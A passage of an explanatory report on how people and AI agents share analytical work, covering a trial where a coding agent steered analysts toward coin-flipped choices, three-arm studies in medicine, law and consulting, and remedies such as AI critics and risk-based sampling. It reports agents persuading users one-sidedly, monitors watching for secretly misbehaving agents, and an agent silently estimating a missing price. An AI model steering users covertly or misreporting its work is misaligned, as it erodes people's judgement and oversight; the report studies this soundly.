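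Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had followed the agent, either. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (staking one's professional reputation on the result), those who followed it on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73.

### Fewer serious flaws

The agent may also have prevented many mistakes. Another 11 people from the same recruitment pool chose to do the task without it. Reviewers who didn't know which analyses had involved the agent found serious flaws in method or code in 6 of those 11 analyses, compared with 3 of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

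A gap as large as 6 in 11 against 3 in 50 would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. But the 11 chose to work alone, and people who turn down a coding agent may differ from those who accept it in programming skill, working habits or effort. Here too, a fair estimate would require random assignment. If even half of the difference were due to the agent, the cooperative might reasonably prefer an analyst who used it, since a sound analysis with an arbitrary weighting is more useful than an invalid one.

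The agent could therefore reduce errors while also making more of the choices. A manager who counted only errors would not notice that the agent was deciding more.

### Was it wrong to agree?

The agent influenced participants by "making the case for only one option", a phrase Cornelißen quotes from the paper. It made its arguments openly, and participants could have rejected any of them. The news coverage tends to assume that the analysts failed, which goes too far. The headline of the 新智元 report describes AI as controlling top experts' decisions, and the article quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind calling the result classic subliminal manipulation.

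There is a good case that following the agent was reasonable. Both options were defensible by design, so choosing the agent's side was never a mistake. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and they had other work to do on the task. An analyst with no strong view of her own has some reason to accept a sound argument from a generally competent adviser. She would also normally assume that the adviser had a reason for choosing that side. That assumption was false here because a coin flip decided the agent's side, but it may often be true in ordinary use, where an agent's preference can reflect what it has learned about good practice.

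This defence works better for the choice than for the report. If an analyst would have argued for the opposite weighting had the coin landed the other way, the board should know that the recommendation depends on the weighting. The board can't learn that from a rating of 71 out of 100 and an explanation that covers only one side. Herdagdelen and colleagues do not claim to know whether participants were persuaded or went along with the agent, but the board would receive the same one-sided account in either case.

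An ordinary agent may also have less influence than the trial's agent, because nobody tells it to pick a side and defend it. It might describe both options or give way at the first objection. But it might also write code that counts every farm equally and never mention that there was a choice, whereas the trial's agent raised each issue and gave the analyst a chance to disagree. The effect in everyday work could therefore be lower or higher than the trial's 72 points.

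Another weakness is that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing their measures after seeing which ones give an interesting result, and here they could in principle have seen some early data. This is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 72 points, and the plan also included two measures whose results were not significant.

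The study used one task with synthetic data, and some of the participants were arguably not experts. Most rated themselves proficient or expert, and all had passed a test of causal inference, but nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), neither experience, education, self-rated skill nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, but a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a useful effect of any of these. People who have spent twenty years studying farm productivity might well have kept their own view of how to measure it.

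### When many teams use the same model

An agent without hidden instructions still favors some options over others. Cornelißen reports that an unmodified agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs on the same task. If coin flips decided the five choices, any particular combination would come up about 3% of the time.

Suppose ten teams with no strong views study similar cooperatives with this agent and follow it as often as the trial's participants did. On each decision, eight or nine teams would probably choose the same option. Any two teams would match on all four decisions about a third of the time, compared with one time in sixteen if they chose at random. Someone who read all ten reports might conclude that the profession agrees on how to measure farm productivity, when most of the agreement comes from one model's default. The researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including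 in AI safety research.

Readers would also lose the information they used to get from disagreement between analysts. When the 73 human teams tested one social-policy hypothesis, they disagreed on the direction of the effect, which showed how much the answer depended on the analysts' choices. If all 73 had followed one agent, the answer would have depended just as much on the agent's choices, but nobody would have noticed. For the same reason, a second analysis by the same agent is a weak check on the first.

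Fields differ in how close they are to this. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Among economists, 39% used a coding agent, compared with 6% in public health. Across all respondents, only 20% regularly used one, but 86% of those who did used Claude Code, or about one respondent in six. The survey may overstate both the 20% and the 86% because it recruited people for a study that offered access to Claude, but adoption may well have grown since March. Users of the same product may also be running different models, whose preferences could differ.

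Shared defaults can be useful. Accounting standards, for example, make thousands of companies measure things the same way, so their accounts are easier to compare. But standard-setters publish their drafts, ask for comments and explain the rule they choose. Nobody consulted the cooperative's members about the agent's tendency to choose one measure of productivity, and its analysts may not know about that tendency. Agents can also be less uniform than the 91% suggests, since agents instructed to hold opposing beliefs have reached opposing conclusions from the same data. A team that wants a range of views can ask for one, but it first has to know that agents tend to make the same choice by default.

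### Remedies that nobody has yet tried in this trial

Herdagdelen and colleagues want agents to give the strongest argument for each option, or to ask for the user's view before offering their own. They also suggest making decision points visible during the work and having analysts state their assumptions. They argue that organisations should decide which choices need a person's own judgement and set aside time for them. The trial did not test any of these proposals. Every participant's agent argued for one side, so there was no comparison group with a more balanced agent.

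In the 38 cases where participants spoke first, the agent's influence was somewhat smaller, at 53 points instead of 72. This gives a rough idea of how much asking for the user's view might help, but participants chose when to speak up, and those who did may have held stronger views to begin with. Even if speaking first accounted for the whole difference, the agent would still have had a large effect.

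Turner suggests a standing instruction for the agent to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before he signs an analysis, he also wants to know how the alternatives would change its conclusions. For the cooperative, this could mean running all sixteen combinations of the four choices, which is little extra work for an agent, and telling the board how many pass its threshold. If nine pass and seven fail, the board has to say what it means by productivity.

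## Does human review make the result better than the AI's own output?

People who work with an AI usually do better than people who work alone. This shows that the AI helped the people, but not that the people improved the AI's work. In experiments that also graded the AI's own output, people tended to improve a weak AI's work and make a strong AI's work somewhat worse.

### Why a study needs three arms

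Suppose a firm scores market reports by the percentage of statements that are correct. Analysts working alone score 70%, the agent alone scores 90%, and analysts who review the agent's report end up at 82%. A study that compared only analysts with and without the agent would show a 12-point gain, even though each review took an analyst an hour and lowered the agent's score by 8 points.

Detecting this requires a study with three arms, or conditions: human alone, AI alone, and human with AI. The firm can then judge whether the agent is worth buying by comparing the assisted analysts with the unaided ones, and whether the review is worth having by comparing the assisted analysts with the agent alone.

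Even a hospital that may not let an AI act alone needs to know how its physicians' changes affect the AI's output, because it has to decide how long they should spend on each review and how readily they should overrule the AI. Some researchers nevertheless consider the AI's performance on its own irrelevant. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question in a clinic is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, because regulators require human oversight. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls for comparing humans alone, AI alone, and humans with AI.

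Studies without an AI-alone arm can make review look better than it is. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 reports, about 86% were positive about human–AI teams, but they compared the teams with human-only practice, and some of the outcomes were speed or user acceptance. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) had nine primary care physicians write plans for patients and then review an AI's recommendations. Their adherence to guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, and they made very few harmful edits. That is a large improvement on the physicians' own plans, but it doesn't show whether the final plans were better than the AI's.

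"Human with AI" can also mean several things. A participant may consult a chatbot during the task, answer first and then see the AI's answer, or correct the AI's finished draft. Only the last is a review of an agent's work in the usual sense, and few three-arm experiments have tested it.

### Merali's experiment with 13 models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments with all three arms. Merali, an economist at Yale, preregistered the experiment and recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online platform Prolific. About 90% of applicants failed the screening, and nearly half of those who passed had at least five years' experience.

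Participants worked either alone or with one of 13 language models, which Merali assigned at random. The tasks, such as interpreting a website test or choosing a steel supplier, took 26 minutes on average. Experienced people from the same profession graded the results out of 7. A submission normally earned $15, plus another $15 if its grade was 5 or higher.

Access to a model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 across all tasks, after adjustment for profession and task. The comparison with AI alone covers only the analytical tasks, which a model could complete without outside tools.

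| Who did the analytical tasks | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Professionals alone | 3.52 |
| Weaker models alone | About 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Professionals with weaker models | About 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | About 5 to 6, and above 6 for the very best |
| Professionals with the strongest models | About 4.3 |

The grade for AI working alone rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). The grade for people working with AI stayed near 4.35 whichever model they used. People with a weak model therefore did better than either people or the model alone, while people with one of the strongest models handed in work about a point worse than the model's own.

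The flat line is uncertain. It is based on 167 assisted participants, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of a tenfold increase runs from roughly −0.33 to +0.27 points. Better models may have helped people a little, but the interval excludes the half-point gain that the models made alone. The AI-alone grades come from 109 responses by 11 models, about ten each, so each model's average is rough. An appendix table shows assisted grades rising with the model's release date, but part of that rise is the difference between having an AI and having none, because Merali includes the unassisted group in that analysis as month zero.

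According to Merali, participants with the strongest models "actively degrade" the output. The experiment doesn't show this directly, because nobody gave them a finished draft to review. They could ask a chatbot whatever they liked and use as much of its answer as they chose. For example, a consultant who asked the best model for three bullet points and wrote the memo herself would never have seen the grade-6 memo she is said to have degraded. The result may reflect how people use a chatbot more than how they correct a report.

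The bonus could also have held grades down, since a 7 paid no more than a 5. But the assisted average was below 5, so many participants missed the bonus. A participant with one of the best models could probably have doubled her pay by submitting its answer unchanged. If she missed the bonus, she either never got that answer or didn't recognise how good it was.

The tasks were short, and the chatbot handled only text and had few tools, so the results may not apply to an agent that works for hours in a company's own files. There are no AI-alone grades for the tasks that needed several steps with outside tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet. On those tasks, access to a model raised people's grades by only 0.27 points, which was not statistically significant.

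### Pooling hundreds of experiments

Research on very different tasks has found much the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. It reports differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, combinations of humans and AI scored 0.64 higher than humans alone but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the 0.23 shortfall puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better one's scores.

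For a reviewer, that average matters less than whether the human or the AI was better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that when the human was better, the combination beat the human by 0.46, and so beat both, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Combinations also gained in creating content and lost in making decisions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at the studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that newer systems worked better with people.

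The update doesn't support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Humans and AI together beat humans alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20, which is still significant. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

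Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. Those 171 come from 54 experiments, and the researchers who tested the AI alone may be those who already suspected it would win.

The standard is also slightly too strict, because in a small experiment the better of two averages is better partly by luck. With 30 people in each condition and two equally good contenders, a combination of the same quality would look about 0.1 worse through luck alone. This might explain some of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

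Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data for the update. They checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. An agent from another developer rechecked 30 more and agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. Vaccaro and colleagues describe their own checks as a sanity check, so the best available estimate of what human review adds comes from AI work that people only partly checked.

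### Physicians with an AI and the AI without physicians

Medicine has the most trials in which an AI answered the same cases as the physicians. The table gives the share of points that each arm earned or questions that it answered correctly.

| Trial | What the physicians did | Physicians alone | AI alone | Physicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Consulted GPT-4 as they wished | 74% | 92% | 76% |
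| Everett and colleagues, AI first | Saw the AI's analysis before answering | 75% | 87% or 90% | 85% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | Answered, saw the AI's analysis, revised | 75% | 87% or 90% | 82% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Answered, saw the AI's answer and sources, revised | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

In the oldest of these studies, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians had an hour in late 2023 to work through up to six written cases. Access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to their scores, while GPT-4 alone scored far higher. GPT-4's solo score came from three runs through the cases with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, whereas the physicians had to write their own prompts, so some of the gap may reflect skill at prompting.

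Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that the AI should diagnose patients unsupervised, because clinicians had examined the patients, picked out the relevant information and written it up before the model received the cases.

A similar trial tested 92 physicians on treatment decisions rather than diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the physicians with GPT-4 again did not automatically beat GPT-4 alone.

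Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to fix the prompting problem. Their 70 physicians pasted each case into a customised GPT-4, which gave its own analysis. Physicians who answered before seeing the analysis also got a comparison of the two opinions. Both they and the physicians who saw the analysis first did better than physicians with conventional resources. They scored between 2 and 8 points below the AI alone, compared with 16 points in the earlier trial. Much of the earlier gap therefore probably arose because physicians didn't get the model's best answer.

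The AI alone still had the highest score, which the preprint gives as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. Neither group differed significantly from it, but with only 30 AI responses in the comparison, the trial could easily have missed a difference of a few points in either direction. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) describes a study in which doctors who gave a second opinion on ChatGPT's diagnosis beat both ChatGPT and doctors alone. Kahn doesn't name the study, but if it is this one, those doctors beat doctors working alone but not the AI.

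The newest trial shows in the most detail what physicians did with the AI's answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin diseases. The physicians answered, saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with passages from its sources, and could then change their own answers. Of the 46, 37 improved and one got worse.

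The published counts make it possible to work out how CORA would have done alone. It was right in 644 of the 736 decisions.

| | CORA right (644) | CORA wrong (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's errors but answered wrongly in 67 cases where CORA was right, so they did worse than if they had accepted all its answers. In 61 of those 67 cases, the physician had started out wrong and did not take CORA's advice. In the other six, the physician abandoned a correct answer that CORA had agreed with. The physicians fell short of CORA mainly because they trusted it too little, but if they had trusted it more, they would probably have missed some of the 31 errors they corrected. They trusted it too much when it was wrong but they thought a source supported it, and gave up a correct answer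 in 15 of 23 such cases.

Multiple-choice questions from public tests may overstate the AI's accuracy, because they may be in the model's training data. On open questions from case reports published after its training, CORA with the same model was right 62% of the time. The two formats are not directly comparable, but a physician reviewing answers of that quality would have many more errors to fix. CORA also ran on Llama-4 Scout, which clinics can run on their own computers. With GPT-5 it did better on both kinds of question.

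Hospital records are harder to interpret than trials. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, a radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, but a treated clot can also dissolve within weeks, and patients who get a second scan are not typical. Over two years, the share of AI-flagged clots that radiologists rejected fell from 30% to 12%, and mortality did not change.

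In an August 2026 JAMA article, Emanuel and colleagues went further than any of these results. They wrote that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians or physician-controlled hybrids at five cognitive tasks, a prospect that is "unsettling but seems probable", as quoted by epocrates. This is a forecast, and the trials so far have mostly covered written cases that someone else had prepared.

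### Legal work

Studies in law tend to compare lawyers with AI without testing the two together. The evaluation company Vals AI gave lawyers and four AI products the same legal research questions and scored the answers on accuracy, authoritativeness and appropriateness. Kahn reports that the lawyers scored 69%, although they could use digital search tools. ChatGPT scored 74%, and three specialised legal products scored between 76% and 78%. The study left out several of the best-known legal products, so it is a better test of how lawyers compare with AI in general than of how they compare with the products large firms use.

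These scores don't show whether a law firm should have its lawyers check the AI's memos, as some now do. Chris Kercher, a litigator at Quinn Emanuel, told Kahn that an AI now drafts the memos that junior lawyers there used to spend days researching and writing. The junior lawyers check the facts and citations and edit the text. A lawyer who scores 69% on her own might raise a 78% draft to 85% by catching bad citations, or lower it to 75% by rewriting sound arguments. A firm could find out which happens fairly cheaply by grading the drafts before and after the junior lawyers work on them.

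Kahn also describes an advertising experiment with a similar gap, since it did not test ads that an AI made and experts then edited. Ads made entirely by AI drew 19% more clicks, while ads that experts made and an AI then edited did worse than the experts' unedited ads.

### Where people did improve on the AI

Human review has improved on the AI's own output in several settings, sometimes by a large margin. *For the record* cites a study of dictated medical notes in which reviewers removed most of the clinically significant errors. Comments from Upwork's experts also helped agents complete more jobs, though part of that gain might have come from simply having a second attempt.

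In Merali's study, the weaker models scored about the same as unaided professionals, but professionals working with those models scored more than half a point higher than either did alone. A person and a model of equal ability can still make different mistakes, so each can make up for the other's.

*Automated Health Care Thematic Analysis Using a Multiagent Large Language Model* found that feedback from junior researchers could improve an AI system's work when it was of moderate quality, but often made it worse when it was already strong. The system sorted passages from interviews into themes, and the standard was how closely the result resembled that of senior researchers. Only four junior researchers took part, so this is more an illustration than a measurement of these effects.

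Results may also depend on how people and AI share the work. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when humans and AI handled different parts of a task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies in the earlier meta-analysis. Humans and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone in studies where participants saw the AI's explanations and later learned whether they had been right, but tended to do worse in studies with explanations and no feedback. Nobody varied these features within a single experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

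Doctors checking their own dictation and Upwork's experts, who had the grading criteria, knew something the AI didn't. The physicians in the diagnostic trials read the same written case as the AI, so they had no such advantage. A manager reviewing a market report is often more like the dictating doctor, since she may know that a distributor changed owners last spring. Better models won't remove that advantage unless someone gives them the information.

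### How the same reviewer can help and harm

As the earlier example of a report with 200 items showed, a reviewer whose habits stay the same can start to do more harm than good when the AI improves. A fuller calculation, again with invented numbers, reproduces much of the pattern in the experiments. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the AI's errors and fixes three quarters of those, so she corrects 37.5% of all errors. She also changes a tenth of the correct items and makes a quarter of those wrong, so she spoils 2.5% of the correct items. The table shows the results for 1,000 items at different levels of AI accuracy if she always works this way.

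| AI's own accuracy | Errors she fixes | Correct items she spoils | Accuracy after review | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 131 | 16 | 76.5% | +11.5 |
| 80% | 75 | 20 | 85.5% | +5.5 |
| 90% | 38 | 23 | 91.5% | +1.5 |
| 95% | 19 | 24 | 94.5% | −0.5 |
| 99% | 4 | 25 | 96.9% | −2.1 |

If she puts right a share f of the AI's errors and makes a share h of its correct items wrong, review helps only when the AI's accuracy is below

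f/(f + h)

For this reviewer, the break-even point is 0.375/0.4, or 93.75%. If she spoiled half as many correct items, it would rise to almost 97%. Fixing twice as many errors would raise it by the same amount, but spoiling fewer items is probably easier, because she could leave an item alone unless she has evidence from outside the report that it is wrong.

With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the reviewer changes 120 of the 1,000 items. About 19 of those changes correct a wrong item, 24 make a right item wrong, and the other 77 or so don't affect whether the item is right. She is unlikely to notice that she is doing harm, because 120 edits look like thorough work to both her and her manager.

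The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' trial corrected 34% of CORA's errors but changed 10% of its correct answers to wrong ones. At those rates, review improves accuracy only if the AI's own accuracy is below about 76%, and CORA's was 87.5%. The physicians corrected 31 errors and introduced 67, so they would have had to introduce no more than 31 to break even.

Real reviewers don't keep to fixed rates. They may change less when they trust the AI more, which reduces the harm from review, and the errors that a better AI still makes may be harder to find, which reduces the benefit. The calculation also doesn't explain Merali's flat line, because reviewed work in the table still improves by 18 points when the AI improves by 30. People whose results don't depend on the model are probably writing their own work with some help more than they are reviewing the model's.

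### What an average leaves out

A review that slightly lowers average accuracy can still be worthwhile if it removes enough serious errors, because average accuracy counts all errors equally.

Suppose 2 of the 50 errors made by the AI that is right 95% of the time are severe, each doing as much damage as 50 ordinary ones. Without review, the total damage is 48 + 100 = 148 units. The reviewer fixes 37.5% of each kind and introduces 24 ordinary errors. On average, that leaves about 54 units of ordinary damage and 62 of severe damage, or 116 in all. Review therefore increases the number of errors but reduces the damage by about a fifth. If just one of the errors she introduces is severe, however, the total rises to about 165, which is more than the damage without review.

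Otherwise usable AI drafts can contain severe errors. In *The effect of using a large language model*, a 2024 study of AI-drafted replies to patients, physicians judged that the unedited draft could cause severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and death in one. Most of the dangerous drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was. The model is now old, and the study doesn't show how many of these errors a physician would catch before sending. Replies that physicians wrote with the AI's help averaged 160 words, compared with 169 for the unedited drafts and 34 for replies physicians wrote alone. The physicians evidently kept much of the drafts' text, though a physician can correct "see us next week" to "go to hospital now" without changing the length.

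In legal research, the equivalent error is an invented case in a court filing. A product that scores 78% may occasionally produce one with little effect on its median score. A lawyer who checked only that every cited case exists might not change the score but still prevent the error most likely to get her into trouble.

None of the trials with an AI-alone arm was large enough to measure how well review catches errors like these. Merali's experts graded 109 AI responses. Even if they had found no severe errors, the true rate could have been as high as about 2.7%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of cases. For Everett and colleagues' 30 AI responses, it could have been as high as about 10%. A hospital that sends 1,000 AI-drafted replies a day would want to know whether the rate is 2% or 0.02%, and how much physician review reduces it.

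## What makes review more effective?

Remedies for weak review can help people catch more of an AI's errors, keep them from spoiling correct work, or give them a better draft to start from. The best-supported remedy is a separate AI critic that checks the draft before a person sees it, which mainly improves the draft. Remedies that aim to improve the reviewer have weaker support, and researchers have tested most of them on single suggestions, such as one answer to accept or reject. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) warns that nearly all her evidence on human oversight predates agents that work for long stretches, and that researchers have rarely tested whether it applies to them.

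This table ranks the remedies by how good the evidence is that they improve the reviewed work.

| Remedy | Tested on | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An AI critic checks first | Coding agents, and people reviewing short programs | Agents solved more tasks, and people missed fewer serious bugs than without a critic |
| 2. Evidence that is cheap to check | Single suggestions | People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when checking became much easier |
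| 3. Choosing what to review | Single factual claims, and agents in simulated misbehaviour | Combining AI and human ratings beat either alone, and targeted review caught more |
| 4. Better displays | Agents | Mixed results from two small experiments |
| 5. Judging first | Mostly single suggestions | People accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but overall accuracy did not improve |
| 6. Pay, feedback and planted errors | Single suggestions | Higher pay helped in one experiment, with little direct evidence on the other two |

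### AI critics that check the work first

An AI critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, OpenAI's CriticGPT, which reviewed short programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors hid subtle bugs in the programs and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good review should find. The researchers then trained the critic to write reviews that contractors would rate highly.

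CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than contractors who reviewed the programs by hand. The contractors had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to, missed fewer serious problems than those working alone.

However, they did not find more than the critic did alone. Instead, they removed some of the bugs it had invented and some of its trivial complaints, so their reviews contained fewer false alarms than the critic's own reviews of similar completeness. This helps because each invented fault takes up someone's time and may lead to a harmful correction. AI reviewers of scientific papers have the same weakness. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 92.3% of the top-rated human reviewer's points were correct. The AI reviewers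 scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower but raised more significant issues.

CriticGPT also objected to some ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. Reviewers who saw these objections agreed in 24% of cases that they revealed a substantial problem. Without a critique, a second contractor marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers find problems, because CriticGPT had already picked out the suspicious answers.

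In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested critics on coding agents. They compared 17 ways of building checks into a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and decides when its work is finished. They used seven models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software projects).

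| Kind of check | Gain on Terminal-Bench, in points | Gain on SWE-bench Verified, in points | Cost compared with no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| Agent rechecks its own work at the end | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | Up to 1.76 times |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

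The critic was a cheap model that received the task and the agent's changes, ran its own tests and sent its findings back to the agent for repair. One agent had to write a pattern for finding dates in log files. The pattern passed the agent's own tests, and the agent declared the task complete. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the computer's address, and the pattern missed the date. Because the critic was starting afresh, it was more likely than the agent to try a different kind of line.

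Giving the critic the agent's full trace as well did not consistently help, and it raised the critic's cost by 29–43%. Adding more critics brought diminishing returns. Four critics raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench to 65.8%, from 62.7% with one, and increased total cost by about a third.

A few models gained nothing or got worse with particular critics. Alibaba employs most of the researchers and makes the critic and two of the seven coding models. But all four critic designs raised average accuracy on both benchmarks, which makes this the best evidence for any remedy tested on agents.

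The experiment had no human reviewer, so it can't show whether a person would improve the repaired work further. After a critic has checked the work, a reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more correct work into which she might introduce errors. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, since both models missed them. It makes sense for a firm to let the critic and the agent finish before a person reviews the work, and then to measure what that review adds.

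### Evidence that is cheap to check

Explanations often fail to help because reading one carefully takes as much effort as doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five online experiments with 731 participants. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's suggestion, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

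In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the route. A list of written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but helped no more than giving no explanation. In an extreme version, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted no wrong suggestions.

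An agent can't highlight its own errors for a reviewer, because if it could detect them, it could fix them. But ordinary software can find some of them by comparing each figure in a market report with the figure on the cited page, or by counting the records that went into a spreadsheet and the records that came out. Such a count would have revealed the 560 missing sales records before anyone read the summary.

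Fact-checkers also judge better when to trust an AI assistant if it shows them only evidence, without its own verdict. In a Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking factual claims in AI output. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own label, explanation and confidence. Their trust matched its reliability better when it showed only search results and evidence.

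For the appliance maker, this favours a link that opens the trade association's page at the sentence giving 4% growth. A paragraph about why the agent considers the association trustworthy would take longer to read and couldn't reveal the error. Jarmak suggests asking what an explanation lets the reviewer check that was previously impossible or too much work. For example, before a firm moves its customer records to a new database, the reviewer learns more from a rehearsal of the move and its reversal than from the agent's reasons for thinking the move will work.

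A list of the agent's assumptions can similarly help reviewers catch omissions, such as the dropped sales records, but only if the agent treats the exclusion as an assumption worth listing.

A link to a source can also make a wrong claim more convincing. In the trial with skin-disease questions, physicians often gave up correct answers when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. The maze experiments couldn't reproduce this problem because seeing whether a wall blocks the path takes no interpretation, while a passage in a medical text may need as much interpretation as the original question.

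### Choosing what to review

A reviewer who can't check everything properly can give priority to work where an error would do serious damage, outputs for which the AI's confidence is low, and actions that nobody can undo. She has to check irreversible actions before the AI takes them. Jarmak adds unfamiliar kinds of case and disagreements between automatic monitors to these priorities.

Jain and colleagues found that using the AI's confidence to combine its ratings with people's gave better results than either alone. Most of the human–AI combinations in the previous section did not achieve this. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), such an improvement depends on people and the AI making different errors, and on having some way to exploit the difference. The AI's confidence can be used for this only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

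The evidence on agents comes from a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues, described by Jarmak, in which monitors watched for secretly misbehaving agents. Having people review only the cases a monitor had flagged, rather than everything, raised the share of misbehaviour caught by about 15% when both approaches wrongly flagged 1% of harmless cases. The experiment was an artificial contest, so the size of the gain may not carry over to office work.

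When harmful actions are rare, even a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can send reviewers mostly false alarms. If agents take 10,000 actions a week and 10 are harmful, a monitor that catches 8 of those will also flag about 100 harmless ones. Only 8 of the 108 flagged actions are harmful, and the reviewer may soon start to approve flagged actions without looking at them.

Selection by risk says nothing about errors in the work that nobody selected. For that, the firm needs a random sample of the rest, which some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already take. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 product descriptions a month and 2% of the unflagged ones contain an error. The chance that a sample of n descriptions includes at least one of these errors is

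1 − 0.98ⁿ

Reviewers also miss errors. If a reviewer catches 60% of them, she will notice an error in only 1.2% of descriptions, so 0.988 replaces 0.98 in the formula.

| Descriptions sampled | Chance of noticing an error, perfect reviewer | Chance if she catches 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 45% |
| 150 | 95% | 84% |
| 250 | 99% | 95% |

A manager who samples 50 descriptions and finds no errors has only weak evidence that the error rate is low. If she finds one error, she still can't tell whether the rate is 2% or 0.5%. To estimate a rate of 2% to within one percentage point either way, she would need to sample about 750 descriptions, even with a perfect reviewer. She can spread the sampling over several months if neither the agent nor the work changes much during that time.

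A reviewer can learn more about hard cases by sampling them separately. The manager may suspect that the agent handles discontinued products badly, but a sample of 150 products from the whole catalogue may include only two or three discontinued ones. She can check 50 discontinued products separately. If she then estimates an overall error rate, she must weight the results by how common such products are.

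### Better displays of the agent's work

An agent's full trace is tiring to read, and a summary can hide the step that went wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports on three Microsoft Research user studies aimed at finding a better display. In each study, 12 participants from a large technology company used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

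In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the normal display. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of those ten, the agent hadn't found the price for a child and had estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

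Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants judged whether each finished answer was correct.

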